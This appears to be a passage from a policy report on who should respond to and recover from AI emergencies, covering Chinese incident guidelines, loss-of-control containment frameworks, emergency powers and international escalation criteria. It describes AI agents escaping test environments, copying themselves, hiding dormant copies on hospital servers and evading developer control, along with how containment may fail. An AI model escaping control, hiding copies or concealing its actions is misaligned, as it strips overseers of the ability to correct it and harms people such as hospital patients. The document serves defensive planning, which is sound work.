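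TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued more detailed guidelines in September 2025. They cover ten categories of incident, including cyber attacks that use AI and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. Chinese law already divides disasters into four levels, from "ordinary" to "particularly serious", and the level helps decide whether a county, city, province or the national government leads the response. This system works for a flood but may not suit an AI service that causes trouble in every province at once and has its servers in only one.

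The guidelines, which are non-binding and meant for companies that provide AI services, also use the four phases of China's emergency law. Zhang and colleagues suggest additions for each phase.

| Phase | What the guidelines ask of companies | What Zhang and colleagues suggest adding |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Prepare before an emergency | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards planned for each |
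| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor continuously, with automated checks on what goes into and comes out of a model | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and checks in data centres for AI that is copying itself |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly | Suspending a critically dangerous model, even for the company's own staff |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess how well the response worked | Inquiries that do not assign blame, and exercises based on past incidents |

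In the table, "recovery and reconstruction" means learning lessons, whereas after an earthquake it means rebuilding houses. Learning lessons is useful to the company but does not help a hospital whose records an AI agent has deleted.

Several national bodies in China already have a part in AI safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers public AI services after a security assessment. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, issues technical warnings, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs a database of software vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Emergency Management coordinates the response to natural disasters and industrial accidents. It is not publicly clear which of them would lead in a large AI emergency.

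The best-known practical test came in early 2026, when Chinese companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In February the industry ministry warned through its database that somebody could mislead the agent or take it over. In March CNCERT warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry association told organisations to monitor their agents and be ready to shut them down.

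Zhang and colleagues present the OpenClaw episode as an early sign of how the Chinese system responds. It is good evidence that several agencies can issue warnings within weeks. It tests very little of the rest of the system, because OpenClaw did not cause a catastrophe that required emergency command or rebuilding.

### Thresholds before a launch

Zhang and colleagues' main proposal, which concerns the first two phases, is that China should require developers to adopt a "frontier safety policy". This policy sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for, which results would call for action and what that action would be. For example, a company might commit to stronger protection against theft if its model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

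China could enforce such a rule more easily than Britain because it already controls the launch of public AI services. Companies must show that a model does not present any of 31 listed risks, which mostly concern harmful content, discrimination, personal rights and reliability. The proposal would add tests for catastrophic dangers and require models to pass them before registration. A draft standard from February 2024 already mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malicious software or makes biological weapons.

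Making the policies compulsory matters because companies have not always kept voluntary promises. Twenty companies agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. According to the paper, eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so by December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the proposal. Tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of, and safety policies contribute little to response and recovery. A launch rule would also do little about models that a company uses only internally. Zhang and colleagues cite research describing the Chinese government as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of AI at once. Officials with all these roles may be reluctant to refuse registration to a leading national company.

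### How common are dedicated arrangements?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public documents from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for detecting and monitoring AI risks, but only around 40% had them for responding to incidents, restoring systems and reviewing what happened. Six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near-misses, and seven had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises.

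These figures probably overstate how well countries have prepared for recovery. The survey combines response, coordination, recovery and review in one indicator, so a country with a good response plan could score well without much of a recovery plan. But some countries may have secret plans that the researchers could not count. Many of the survey's contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, though one of its two leaders was a Cambridge researcher who chairs the EU's scientific panel.

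Schwab and colleagues examined individual rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier AI developer. Only 22% of the rules were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on their findings, so Britain's arrangement is typical. Four-fifths of the institutions involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and incident reports went through channels that governments had created for other purposes.

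Using an existing channel for AI incidents is cheap and people already know how it works, but it may miss an incident altogether. Cyber rules generally apply when somebody damages a computer system or gains access to its data. An AI system that teaches its user to make a biological weapon does neither, as The Strategist points out, and treating this as a cyber incident could put the wrong minister in charge. The article recommends that Australia adopt a dedicated AI crisis plan that sets out in advance who can authorise what. Existing emergency services would still do most of the work on the ground, so the plan would mainly need to connect them with developers and data centres.

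All these surveys assess rules more than results. Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared eight jurisdictions, also warn that a documented commitment does not prove that anyone complies with it.

In the table below, "nobody" means that no public institution is known to have the task specifically for AI. The police, local governments or emergency services may still have general duties.

| Function | European Union | Britain | China |
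|---|---|---|---|
| Promote AI | Commission, including the AI Office, and member states | Government departments | National ministries and local governments |
| Assess advanced models | AI Office, with legal powers but unfinished test facilities | AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers | Developers, with an official review before public launch |
| Make and enforce rules | AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most systems | Existing regulators, mainly for the use of AI | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
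| Contain an emergency | Nobody; the Commission can restrict a model, and cyber teams can help victims | Nobody; three organisations are working on a plan | Nobody clearly in the lead; several agencies issue warnings |
| Investigate independently | Nobody; the AI Office investigates as a regulator | Nobody; ministers have promised proper reviews | Nobody |
| Organise recovery | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
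| Decide when to resume | The Commission if it has restricted the model, otherwise the developer | Nobody; the developer decides | The authorities for a public service they have suspended, nobody for internal work |

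## Proposals for responding to and recovering from an AI emergency

Governments have largely not assigned responsibility for recovering from an AI emergency. Researchers have done more, mostly by planning for a loss of control. They describe the work in some detail but rarely say which institution should do it.

### RAND's list of tasks

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines what governments and developers should do if human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI system. It found that early warning depends mainly on developers, who test their models before release and monitor them afterwards with few outside checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use. Developers' safety policies had no common approach to escalation and no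 clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

The table shows who would do what under their main recommendations.

| Stage | Developers | Governments | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Improve the tests for warning signs, with outside researchers | Share information and track computing resources | Agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it |
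| Escalation | Write escalation procedures and practise them | Consider mandatory reporting, and protect whistleblowers | Coordinate across industries and borders, with the AI safety institutes |
| Containment | Prepare fast and flexible containment measures | Help protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Research better containment methods and improve safety practices |

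The developer carries out the containment, but Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. By then the system may be running on other people's computers, where the developer has no authority. The recommendations do not give a public institution the power to step in at that point, and they do not cover rebuilding after containment and mitigation.

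### Gruetzemacher's response and resilience

Gruetzemacher distinguishes losses of control that would be extremely hard to reverse from those that would be irreversible. The first kind requires plans for response and recovery, but only work done beforehand can help with the second, because no response to it can succeed.

Gruetzemacher's proposed response has two steps. Containment cuts the AI system off from what it depends on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories or electricity. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. After an accident, this might only require disabling the mechanism that let a group of agents coordinate. Computers would restart in a "safe mode" while engineers checked them. A system that resists is much harder to remove, and Gruetzemacher admits that the only sure method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely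 or replace the equipment.

He sorts containment into three classes. Class 0 disrupts no more than one data centre. Class 1 restricts networks, cloud computing regions or robots. Class 2 shuts down essential infrastructure such as power, and could harm billions of people. The threshold for each class should be roughly the damage the containment itself would do.

Suppose that disconnecting a cloud region would cost $500 million, and that an AI system operating there outside human control would do $10 billion of damage. If disconnection is certain to prevent that damage, it is worth the cost once responders think there is more than a 5% chance that the threat is real (0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million). If hospitals and shops had good backups, and disconnection cost only $100 million, the threshold would fall to 1%, so responders could act earlier, on weaker evidence.

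This is largely why Gruetzemacher emphasises resilience. Stockpiles of food and medicine, along with backup power, would make a shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order one. Other measures would keep containment possible. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation, and power stations could have physical switches that no hacker can bypass. He is unsure which organisations could manage such a programme. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for society's resilience, but he notes that the public cannot tell whether its plans are adequate for a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

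The framework leaves out detection and verification, and Gruetzemacher accepts that the boundaries between his classes are blurred. He also says little about coordination between countries, although a system that had spread widely would almost certainly have crossed borders.

### Functions without institutions

Both studies divide functions without proposing separate bodies for response and recovery. Their stages resemble the work of Barnett's two forces, but a single agency could carry out every stage.

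Nobody appears to have published a proposal that pairs a response body with a recovery body for AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, names incident response as one of three capacities that the federal government needs, alongside awareness of new risks and faster policymaking. It does not list recovery as a separate capacity.

Several proposals would create a response body alone or combine most of the work in one place:

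- *The AI Kill Switch is Dead*, a blog post, proposes a small "Super-Intelligence Response Team" of government experts and the heads and chief scientists of the main AI companies. *The AI Kill Switch is Dead* would let this team halt a dangerous system. The executives would bring expertise, but they might have to decide whether to shut down their own model or a competitor's.
- Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes an international consortium that would carry out the most advanced AI research, limit the computing power that everyone else could use, and maintain an emergency "kill switch". It would understand the technology well. But its own research could cause the emergency, and it would then have to police itself.
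- Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, argues that an AI "czar" is not enough and that the United States needs a whole department. Orynbayev helped steer Kazakhstan through the financial crisis of 2008, when speed and a clear chain of command mattered a great deal.

The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* said in April 2026 that no proposed legislation covered the crisis itself. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed since then, would create shutdown powers, and Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that it could also require developers to move dependent services to a backup. That would help some customers keep working, but it would not restore records a hospital had lost.

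### What a response body would need

A response body would need authority over both developers and the companies that provide their computing power. A developer can stop its own training run, but a data centre can disconnect the machines even if the developer refuses or can't be reached. The response body would also need to make providers trace an attack to the customer behind it, to avoid a repeat of the week-long delay at Hugging Face.

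The body should first order the least damaging measure that is likely to work. It might limit an AI system's internet access, then reduce its computing power, then shut it down. If the system acts quickly, there may not be time to try each measure in turn, so the law should allow the body to skip the milder ones if it records why.

An emergency team would need technical staff on call. Keeping one expert on duty around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff also need holidays and training. A duty team of eight would need about 40 experts. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's AI centre at least $84 million a year, partly so that the centre can advise senior officials and companies directly. That money is meant for much more than an emergency team, but such a team could share the centre's engineers.

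Staff would have to practise with the people who own the machines. Miotti suggests drills that measure how long regulators take to halt a training run or withdraw a model. The officials who would authorise a large shutdown need practice too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council committee dealt with a "robot insurgency". In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran exercises about a loss of control at an AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what AI models could do.

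The body needs a trigger for its powers, and IST's severity scale could provide one. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people could still reverse the situation. At Level 3 they can, at least in theory, but at Level 4 that ability may be breaking down and the AI system may be hiding what it does.

It would be better to give the response body temporary powers at Level 3 than to wait until Level 4, when those powers would stop working. Any longer or broader powers would need approval from a higher authority. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, grades incidents by how long they last as well as how severe they are. These grades could help set time limits, since a brief deviation does not justify months of special powers.

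Each emergency order should name the company, systems and computers it covers, and should expire after a few days unless somebody outside the response body renews it. Otherwise the response body could gradually extend an order about one training run into control over a whole industry.

### What a recovery body would need

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responds to disasters in the United States and pays for much of the recovery. Its recent history shows why a recovery body needs protected funding. *Trump Wants to Shutter FEMA* (Bittle, 2026) reports that Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, froze almost all disaster recovery. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a presidential review council also called the agency a bottleneck that delays states trying to rebuild quickly.

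Separating recovery from response would not by itself protect its funding, because a minister could freeze a separate body's budget just as easily as a combined one's. A reserve fund with its own legal basis would help more. Leading AI developers could pay into it, much as banks pay for deposit protection. Rates could rise for companies whose agents keep escaping, so that careful developers would not subsidise careless ones.

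The fund would also need rules for paying compensation quickly. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts warn that American law may not cover harm by rogue agents. A hospital with no access to its records cannot wait years for a court to decide whether the law covers its losses. The recovery body could pay the hospital first, then take over its claim and sue the developer. If the claim failed, the fund would bear the loss.

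Businesses that the response body disconnected by mistake should also be able to claim compensation. This would make it easier for the response body to act quickly when the situation is uncertain, but it could also make that body careless, since another institution would pay for its errors. The recovery body could reduce that danger by publishing what each shutdown cost.

The body responsible for restoring services would need authority as well as money. It would have to decide which hospitals get scarce engineers first, and it might need to make cloud companies lend spare capacity. It should not be able to reconnect a network that the response body still considers dangerous.

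Finally, the recovery body needs to last for years, because patients with missed diagnoses may take that long to discover the harm, even though computers may be working again within weeks. CEPR's *The Unraveling of FEMA* describes how the agency had two acting administrators in 2025 while a council considered whether it should exist. A recovery body in that position would struggle to keep a promise to pay compensation over ten years.

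### An invented incident

In a hypothetical case, a developer rents part of a commercial data centre to train a model. On day 1, agents from the training run escape their test environment and enter the computer systems of 12 hospitals. Doctors lose access to test results and prescriptions, and the hospitals switch to paper. The hospitals' security staff assume that criminals are responsible for the intrusion.

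On day 2 the data centre's owner traces the traffic to the developer. Responders disconnect the training computers on day 3, and the agents stop. The responders find the last dormant copy on a hospital server in week 2. The hospitals restore full service in week 6.

**Disconnecting computing capacity.** The data centre that runs the agents also runs the hospitals' X-ray software. Disconnecting the whole site on day 2 would stop the agents sooner, but the hospitals would lose their X-rays. The director of a single agency has to answer for both results and can decide at once. A lead agency can settle an argument between its cyber experts and the health department, but it may need another agency's legal power to order the disconnection. Separate bodies can act quickly if the response body decides alone, though it should still telephone the recovery body, which knows which services the hospitals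 cannot do without.

**Preserving evidence.** The agents reached 300 hospital servers. Copying each server's memory and disks takes four hours, so ten teams working 12 hours a day would need ten days to copy them all, or two days to copy a sample of 60. Investigators want the full set because they don't yet know which servers matter, but the hospitals want to wipe the servers and start again. A single agency can choose quickly, but the evidence may show that its own inspectors approved weak safeguards. If separate bodies handle response and recovery, the dispute arises between them at the handover, because the response body needs the copies and the recovery body needs the servers.

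**Ending the emergency.** Suppose the law ends the emergency after two weeks without new activity, which happens in week 4, two weeks before the hospitals return to normal. A single agency might keep its emergency powers until week 6 because the hospitals have not recovered, although disconnecting a data centre would not restore their records. A lead agency might stand down in week 4 before the health department is ready to take over. A separate response body has less reason to stay in charge, but the recovery body may refuse to accept servers it does not trust. The recovery body should have started work on day 1, so that the handover transfers authority over a recovery already under way.

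**Allowing training to resume.** The developer wants to restart in week 3 because it is paying for idle computers. A single agency can refuse, but if it approved the original training run, it may be tempted to blame the hospitals' security. A lead agency's authority may end with the emergency. Neither the response body nor the recovery body is suited to decide, because they know about the danger and the damage but may not know whether the new safeguards work. Unless the law gives the decision to a regulator, the developer can resume in week 4, when the emergency orders have expired but doctors are still using paper.

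| Decision | Single agency | Lead agency | Separate response and recovery bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect computing capacity | Director decides; fast, but with no outside check | Lead agency decides; it may wait for another agency's legal power | Response body decides; fast, but the recovery body deals with the consequences |
| Preserve evidence | Director decides; the agency may be protecting itself | Lead agency decides; police and health officials may appeal to their ministers | Response body decides until the handover, then the recovery body; they may disagree over the same servers |
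| End the emergency | Director decides; the agency may keep its powers too long | Lead agency decides; the next agency may not be ready | Response body proposes and recovery body accepts; a minister has to settle a refusal |
| Allow training to resume | Director decides; the agency may have approved the first run | Regulator decides if the law says so, otherwise the developer | Regulator decides if the law says so, otherwise the developer |

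In this example, a single agency works best for the first three days. Separate bodies have a clearer advantage later, when one should be giving up its powers and the other should be spending money for years. But they need a higher authority to settle disputes over evidence and the handover, and a regulator to decide about training.

### Emergency powers that do not end

Governments often keep emergency powers longer than they first intended. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended it six times, and by the time it ended two years later, a new law had made several of its powers permanent. In the United States, Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. An expiry date offers weak protection if the people who want the powers can easily renew them.

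AI makes this worse because nobody may be able to prove that the danger has passed. Gruetzemacher wants each escalating measure to stay in place until responders have verified that it is safe to lift. That is sensible against a system that may have hidden copies, but a search that finds none could mean that none exist or that they are well hidden. A cautious official would always have a reason to wait another month. A government could also use this uncertainty as an excuse to keep a foreign or politically unwelcome company shut down.

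One answer is to let a restriction outlast the emergency power used to impose it. A few suspect servers could stay disconnected for years under ordinary law, with a right of appeal, while the response body lost its special authority over everyone else. Each renewal could also be harder to obtain than the last. The response body might extend an order once on its own, but a second extension might need a judge's approval and a third a vote in parliament. A vote does not guarantee restraint, as France's experience shows, but it makes politicians defend the decision in public.

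A separate response body is easier to close than a department with many other duties, as the UN's Ebola mission showed. But its staff have a reason to keep finding dangers if they expect to lose their jobs when the emergency ends. Giving them a right to return to their previous employers would reduce this temptation.

These details may soon matter in the United States. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could attract very large majorities in Congress after the November 2026 elections. A majority that large could pass a shutdown power without much argument over how it ends.

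### A recovery body with nothing to recover

The strongest argument against a new recovery body is that a government could give the work to an existing disaster agency, which already has local offices and experience of paying claims. Serious AI emergencies may be rare, so a new body could spend years waiting for one. Its experts would probably leave, and finance ministers would look to cut its budget. Most of the work after the hypothetical incident concerns hospitals, and only a small part requires knowledge of AI.

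A small permanent staff inside a general recovery agency may therefore be enough. Between emergencies, they could do the resilience work Gruetzemacher wants, such as checking backups and arranging spare computing capacity. *Small Wars Journal* (2026) suggests preparing hospitals to handle mass casualties while their computer systems are impaired. Such preparation would be useful even if the next failure had nothing to do with AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrows a similar approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing what the next threat will be or when it will come.

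Years without an emergency would still make the work politically vulnerable. According to CEPR, the Trump administration dismantled a popular FEMA programme that paid for measures to reduce disaster damage. Governments racing to lead in AI may also see resilience as a distraction. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues instead that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive national strategy. This argument is useful for persuading officials who would not pay for safety alone.

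### When prevention is the only hope

The most serious objection is that some losses of control would leave no functioning government to organise a recovery. In those cases, engineers in a response body might have done more good by making models safer beforehand. Gruetzemacher largely accepts this, since his framework has no response plan for cases where recovery is impossible. But he thinks resilience could move some cases from impossible to extremely costly. A physical shutdown switch at a power station, for example, might give people a chance they would otherwise not have.

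Officials also will not know at the start of an emergency whether control can be regained. If they wrongly assume it can't, they may give up while containment could still work. The incidents disclosed so far have been far less severe than a permanent loss of control, but they still left victims with systems to repair.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Mengesha argued that prevention alone is not enough. Even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every failure. If a company ran 50 risky tests in a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Mengesha agrees that prevention is still the best investment against extinction, but argues that the next dollar may do more good in response planning because companies and governments have neglected it for so long.

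Emergency preparation is neglected because a company that prepares pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. AI companies and governments have a similar problem if none of them knows what the others would do in an emergency.

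Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside for it. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and incompatible plans. A company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. In the hypothetical incident, such a plan might have shown beforehand that disconnecting the developer's data centre would also cut off the hospitals' X-rays.

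Companies have reasons to resist, since a published trigger limits their freedom to decide later and a badly chosen one could halt valuable work unnecessarily. Detailed plans might also help an attacker, although Mengesha would allow the authority to restrict who sees them. The registry would not replace either body, because it would not command anyone during an emergency or pay for the damage.

Planning for recovery could make developers less careful if they expected the public to pay for their mistakes. Mervyn King had the same worry about rescuing banks in 2007. The best protection is to make developers pay for the recovery fund and keep them liable for the harm they cause. The fund should pay affected organizations, such as hospitals, without waiting for legal cases to end.

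## Proposals for separate international bodies

A national response body can disconnect a data centre in its own country but not one abroad, and an escaped AI system could be running in several countries at once. Proposals for international bodies mostly cover work done before an emergency, such as agreeing on standards and checking that countries follow them. Few name anyone to direct the response, and hardly any mention recovery.

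### Inspection apart from enforcement

The usual model for these proposals is international control of nuclear technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a single international authority would have controlled the raw materials and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Hatz cites research that attributes the Soviet Union's refusal to its belief that the plan would preserve American dominance.

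States later accepted an arrangement that divides the work. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check. If the inspectors find a problem, the agency's 35-country board votes on whether to report it to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

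North Korea was an early test of the division between the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects, and the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium only once, about 90 grams of it. The inspectors' samples suggested several extractions. In February 1993 they asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board voted by 28 to 2 to report it to the Security Council. China voted against the report but could not veto it. It could veto a Council resolution, and the one passed on 11 May only asked North Korea to reconsider and admit the inspectors. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the first report, when North Korea had already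 tested a nuclear weapon.

The split protected the inspectors' finding, because the board could report the breach without first agreeing on a punishment. It also gave the agency some independence from its most powerful members. In March 2003 the agency told the Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, although the United States was about to invade partly on the claim that it had.

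The split is harder to blame for the delay over North Korea, because China would have opposed sanctions whichever institution could impose them. If the agency had held that power, China would probably have demanded a veto there too, and the board might never have reported the breach.

An AI version of the treaty would be harder to establish. AI inspections would fall mainly on the United States and China, which both have a veto, whereas the treaty's inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. According to research that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The United States and China have not reached a similar understanding about AI. Speed is also a problem, because the Council took 40 days to pass even its mild resolution on North Korea, while the agents at Hugging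 Face did their damage in two or three days.

### Four bodies for advanced AI

In 2023 Ho and colleagues grouped their eight international functions into four possible institutions.

| Proposed body | Main work | Existing models | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
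| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency | Keeping up with the technology, and persuading countries to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced systems and share access to them | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous technology along with the useful kind |
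| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models, and drawing safety researchers away from the companies |

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" groups functions that would support one another and that have a precedent in an existing organisation. Its proposed Governance Organization, for instance, would write a standard, help national regulators apply it, and possibly check compliance. After helping dozens of regulators, the body would know which parts of its standard do not work, but it might also go easy on a country whose rules it helped to write.

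The proposal leaves open how thoroughly the organisation would check countries' compliance. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could review each country's laws and enforcement, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Or it could inspect large data centres, which would be the closest to nuclear inspection and the hardest to negotiate.

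The scientific commission needs a buffer between its experts and the governments that appoint them. The IPCC tries to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it can draw on much more research than exists on the risks of advanced AI. One recent IPCC report had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach agreement, and suggest that smaller, less official panels might do better.

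The Collaborative has the most obvious conflict in its mandate, because it would have to spread advanced AI to countries that lack it while keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Ho and colleagues think a clear mandate and strict security could manage this, but the two aims would still conflict in every decision to share a powerful model.

The four bodies would also depend on one another. A country might get access to the Collaborative's models only if it followed the Governance Organization's standards, or other countries might refuse to import AI from places that the Governance Organization had not certified. This would give countries a reason to join, but a late or mistaken certificate from one body could also cut a country off from another's services.

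Ho and colleagues come closest to proposing emergency work when they suggest that the Collaborative could use its own AI to repair weaknesses in essential infrastructure. That would have been useful in October 2026, when governments and companies were rushing to fix PHP. But the Collaborative could only have offered its help, with no authority to direct anybody.

### Bodies for stability and disputes

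In LawAI's 2023 literature review, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos classify bodies for stabilisation and emergency response separately from those for scientific assessment, enforcement and joint research.

In 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman made one of the better-known proposals, for a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis, to coordinate national authorities. It monitors risks and agrees standards but cannot compel its members to act, so an AI version would be a coordinating council rather than a response body.

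*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and others, divides international work among a commission that sets limits on AI development, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal. The commission could restrain the laboratory, and a government that disagreed could take its case to the tribunal. The consortium Miotti proposed a year later is weaker in this respect, because it would do the most dangerous research and also police itself.

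The tribunal would work only as long as powerful countries kept accepting it. The World Trade Organization had a respected appeals body for trade disputes, but the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the body has had too few to hear a case. The commission would need a way to enforce its limits while a dispute was pending, or a government could keep a prohibited project running by appealing.

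### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, a 2020 paper by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, draws on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body has more political weight and spares poorer countries the cost of attending dozens of separate meetings. But it is slow to create, may have to weaken its rules to attract every country, and is hard to replace if it turns out badly.

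Later events support the view that smaller groups of governments can act faster. A United Nations advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI in September 2024. The General Assembly agreed to create one in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, about 17 months after the recommendation. Governments announced a network of AI safety institutes in May 2024, and it first met six months later, in November. The network had ten founding members, compared with 193 members of the United Nations. It was quicker partly because it left out China, but it cannot deal with a large part of the problem without China.

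There is also good evidence that governments engage in forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body suits them. The United States voted against appointing the members of the UN panel and prefers direct agreements and groups of allies. China supports a central role for the United Nations but has also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. A single body would make forum shopping harder only if both countries joined and stayed.

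It is less clear that separate bodies would be more resilient. No second body could take over the WHO's work when it lost its American funding, and several smaller organisations might have lost less. But several AI institutes would provide little protection if they all relied on the same American companies for access to models. The White House's reported request to keep new models from British testers in September 2026 could equally have covered every other country's institutes.

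Cihon and his coauthors also worried that an industry or a powerful government could capture a single central body. No central AI regulator has existed long enough to test this. Having many bodies would not guarantee protection, because few experts can understand an advanced model and AI companies employ a large share of them.

Cihon and his coauthors thought a well-designed central body could be valuable for a coherent set of problems, but that locking in a poor one could be worse than fragmentation. Receiving warnings about serious incidents is a good candidate for centralising, because a company in a hurry should not have to choose among several offices. Safety research is better divided among separate teams, since they may find different mistakes.

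### When an incident becomes international

A central office for warnings would have to decide which ones to act on. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded more than 7,900 AI incidents in 2024. That is about 22 a day, and most would not need discussion between heads of government.

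*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of eight tests that leads to an escalation that mobilises other countries, an alert that offers them information or support, or no action.

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Is the system of a kind that the rules cover? Gomez and colleagues would not exclude any field, including military AI.
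3. Does the incident call for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should judge them together?
5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm, Level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders in a way that one country cannot contain?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others, even though the incident itself has stopped spreading?
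8. Was it a near-miss that revealed a weakness other developers may share? If so, they should at least receive an alert.

Under the third test, three kinds of event call for immediate escalation, even without proof of harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a model that could greatly help people who want to misuse it; and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. Waiting for proof would be dangerous because a developer can often see that somebody has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it. California's rule has this weakness, since it counts a loss of control only after a death or injury.

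The July breach of Hugging Face would probably have met the third condition on its first day. OpenAI was the only organisation able to recognise this, and it took more than a week to do so. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry" and argue that it supports mandatory reporting, because developers see most dangers first and have the least reason to report them.

An immediate trigger could also produce too many alarms. If 500 escapes met the condition over a three-month summer, other governments would receive more than five urgent warnings a day and might soon stop reading them. If a company stops an escape within minutes and it never leaves the company's network, it could lead to an alert instead. Full escalation could be kept for escapes that reach outsiders or that the company cannot stop.

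The seventh test depends on how much of the damage is permanent. Gomez and colleagues express this as D, which runs from 0 when everything can be recovered to 1 when nothing can. They put the total harm at

C × N × D + R,

where C is the cost for each victim, N the number of victims and R the cost of reaching a new normal. (They write R as C with a subscript.) Suppose an AI agent corrupts the records of 200 clinics, which would each lose $1 million if all their records were gone for good, and that new systems would cost $20 million. If a tenth of the records are permanently lost, the harm is 200 × $1 million × 0.1 + $20 million = $40 million. On the first day, though, responders may know only that no more than half are lost, which gives $120 million. Gomez and colleagues would escalate on the worst plausible value of D and revise it later, because a government that wrongly treats permanent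 damage as temporary may lose its chance to prevent more.

Gomez and colleagues assess D separately for four stages of recovery. The first is stopping the harmful process, and the second is regaining control of the system. In the third, engineers restore the technology, and in the fourth, society recovers, for example by regaining trust in its institutions. Each stage requires the one before it, so Gomez and colleagues treat the third and fourth as lost if nobody can regain control. A response body could reasonably stand down after the second stage, while the third and fourth might take a recovery body months or years.

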